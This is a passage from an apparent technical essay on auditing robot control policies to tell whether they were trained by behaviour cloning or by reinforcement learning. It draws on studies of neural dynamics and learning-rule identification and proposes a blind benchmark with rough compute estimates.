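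*Human-Like Navigation Behavior* (2022) points out that both navigation studies found that skill alone does not make behaviour human-like. This is mildly encouraging for a tester, because two policies can succeed equally often and still move in recognisably different ways. Devlin and colleagues suggest that judges might make finer distinctions if they could interact with a player instead of watching. They cite earlier work by Groß and colleagues in which a discriminator that could question the system it was judging did better than one that only observed. A tester can question a control policy in this way by pushing the arm or moving the sensor.

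### Evidence from inside the network

An auditor who can inspect a policy's internal activity has more evidence about how it was trained. *Brain-like neural dynamics for behavioral control develop through reinforcement learning* (Codol and colleagues, 2024) compares networks trained by supervised learning with networks trained by reinforcement learning to control a simulated primate arm. It also compares the activity inside both kinds of network with recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys making the same movements. Only the reinforcement-learned networks matched the monkeys in both the geometry of the activity and how it changed over time. The match depended on giving the simulated arm realistic mechanics.

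The training signal can therefore leave a trace in a network's activity even when the body and the movements are the same. Behaviour also differed when the researchers disturbed the movement. The monkeys and the reward-trained networks adapted in strikingly similar ways, and the supervised networks did not. This fits the expectation that disturbances separate the two kinds of training better than undisturbed performance does. But supervised learning is a broader category than behaviour cloning, so the result does not show how often such a test would correctly identify a behaviour-cloned policy. An auditor testing a warehouse robot would also have no animal data for comparison, and would need reference networks of both kinds trained on the same task.

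Portes, Schmid and Murray, in *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (2022), study how activity changes during learning. They simulate an experiment in which a monkey moves a cursor with its brain activity, through a decoder that the experimenter controls. A network first learns the task with one decoder, then has to relearn it with another.

To correct itself from an error in the cursor's position, a supervised learner needs to know how much each neuron moves the cursor. A brain could only estimate this for a new decoder, and its estimate would be off. A reward-based learner needs no estimate, because it tries small random changes and keeps those that help. Let $D$ be the true decoder, $M$ the learner's estimate of how to send errors back through it, $\epsilon$ the cursor error and $h$ the neural activity. If the random variation is equally strong in all neurons, the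 predicted changes to the connections are proportional to

$$\Delta W_{\text{supervised}}\propto\sum M\epsilon h^{\top},\qquad \Delta W_{\text{reward}}\propto\sum D^{\top}\epsilon h^{\top}$$

with the sums taken over moments during learning. Each prediction implies a change in how the network's activity flows from one moment to the next. Portes and colleagues estimated the real change from recordings made early and late in learning, then checked which prediction it correlated with more strongly. In their simulations, this identified the learning rule.

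The method depends on the supervised learner having an inaccurate model of the decoder. If $M$ equals $D^{\top}$, the two predictions are identical. Engineers who clone a robot policy normally use backpropagation, which calculates each connection's contribution exactly, so this particular difference disappears.

The general idea could still apply to robots if the auditor has two checkpoints, some demonstrations and a candidate reward. The auditor would calculate the direction in which cloning those demonstrations would have moved the network's weights, do the same for the reward, and check which direction is closer to the actual change between the checkpoints. None of these studies tried this on control policies. The comparison would be difficult if a policy had learned from both signals in turn, or if the demonstrations and the reward favoured the same actions.

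Portes and colleagues also mention a study by Nayebi and colleagues, who trained a classifier to identify the optimisation method used to train an image-recognition network from the network's weight changes and activity. Like the maze classifier, it learned from labelled examples. Internal evidence could be especially useful when a student policy behaves exactly like its reward-trained teacher, since two networks can produce the same actions by different internal processes. But if the student reuses most of the teacher's network, the two would also look much the same internally.

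### A missing benchmark

All these methods still need to be tested in a blind trial, in which testers receive control policies without their training records and try to identify how each one was trained. There seems to be no published benchmark of this kind, although one may exist under a name that is hard to search for. In the studies above, the experimenters either knew which policy was which or were investigating a different question, such as whether the player was human.

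Building a set of policies to test this would take a lot of computing time but is feasible. If testers identify about 80% of policies correctly, measuring that figure to within 10 percentage points takes about 64 policies. Suppose half of them learn from reward and each needs as much training as the plate-task policies of Liu and colleagues, which took about 42 hours on one graphics processor. Training those 32 policies would take 56 days on the same processor.

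The choice of policies would matter more than their number. The clones and the reward-trained policies should succeed equally often in ordinary conditions, or testers could score well just by calling the weaker ones clones. Each group should include several training recipes, using clean and noisy demonstrations for the clones and different rewards and starting points for the reward-trained policies. Some recipes should appear only in the final test, to show whether a method works on recipes that weren't used to develop it. Reward-tuned clones and distilled students need their own categories, since neither "cloned" nor "reward-trained" describes them accurately.

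Testers should give probabilities as well as verdicts, and scoring should penalise confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. A tester who multiplied likelihood ratios from overlapping tests and reported odds of 76 to 1 in favour of behaviour cloning would then score badly if the policy turned out to be a fragile one trained by reinforcement learning.
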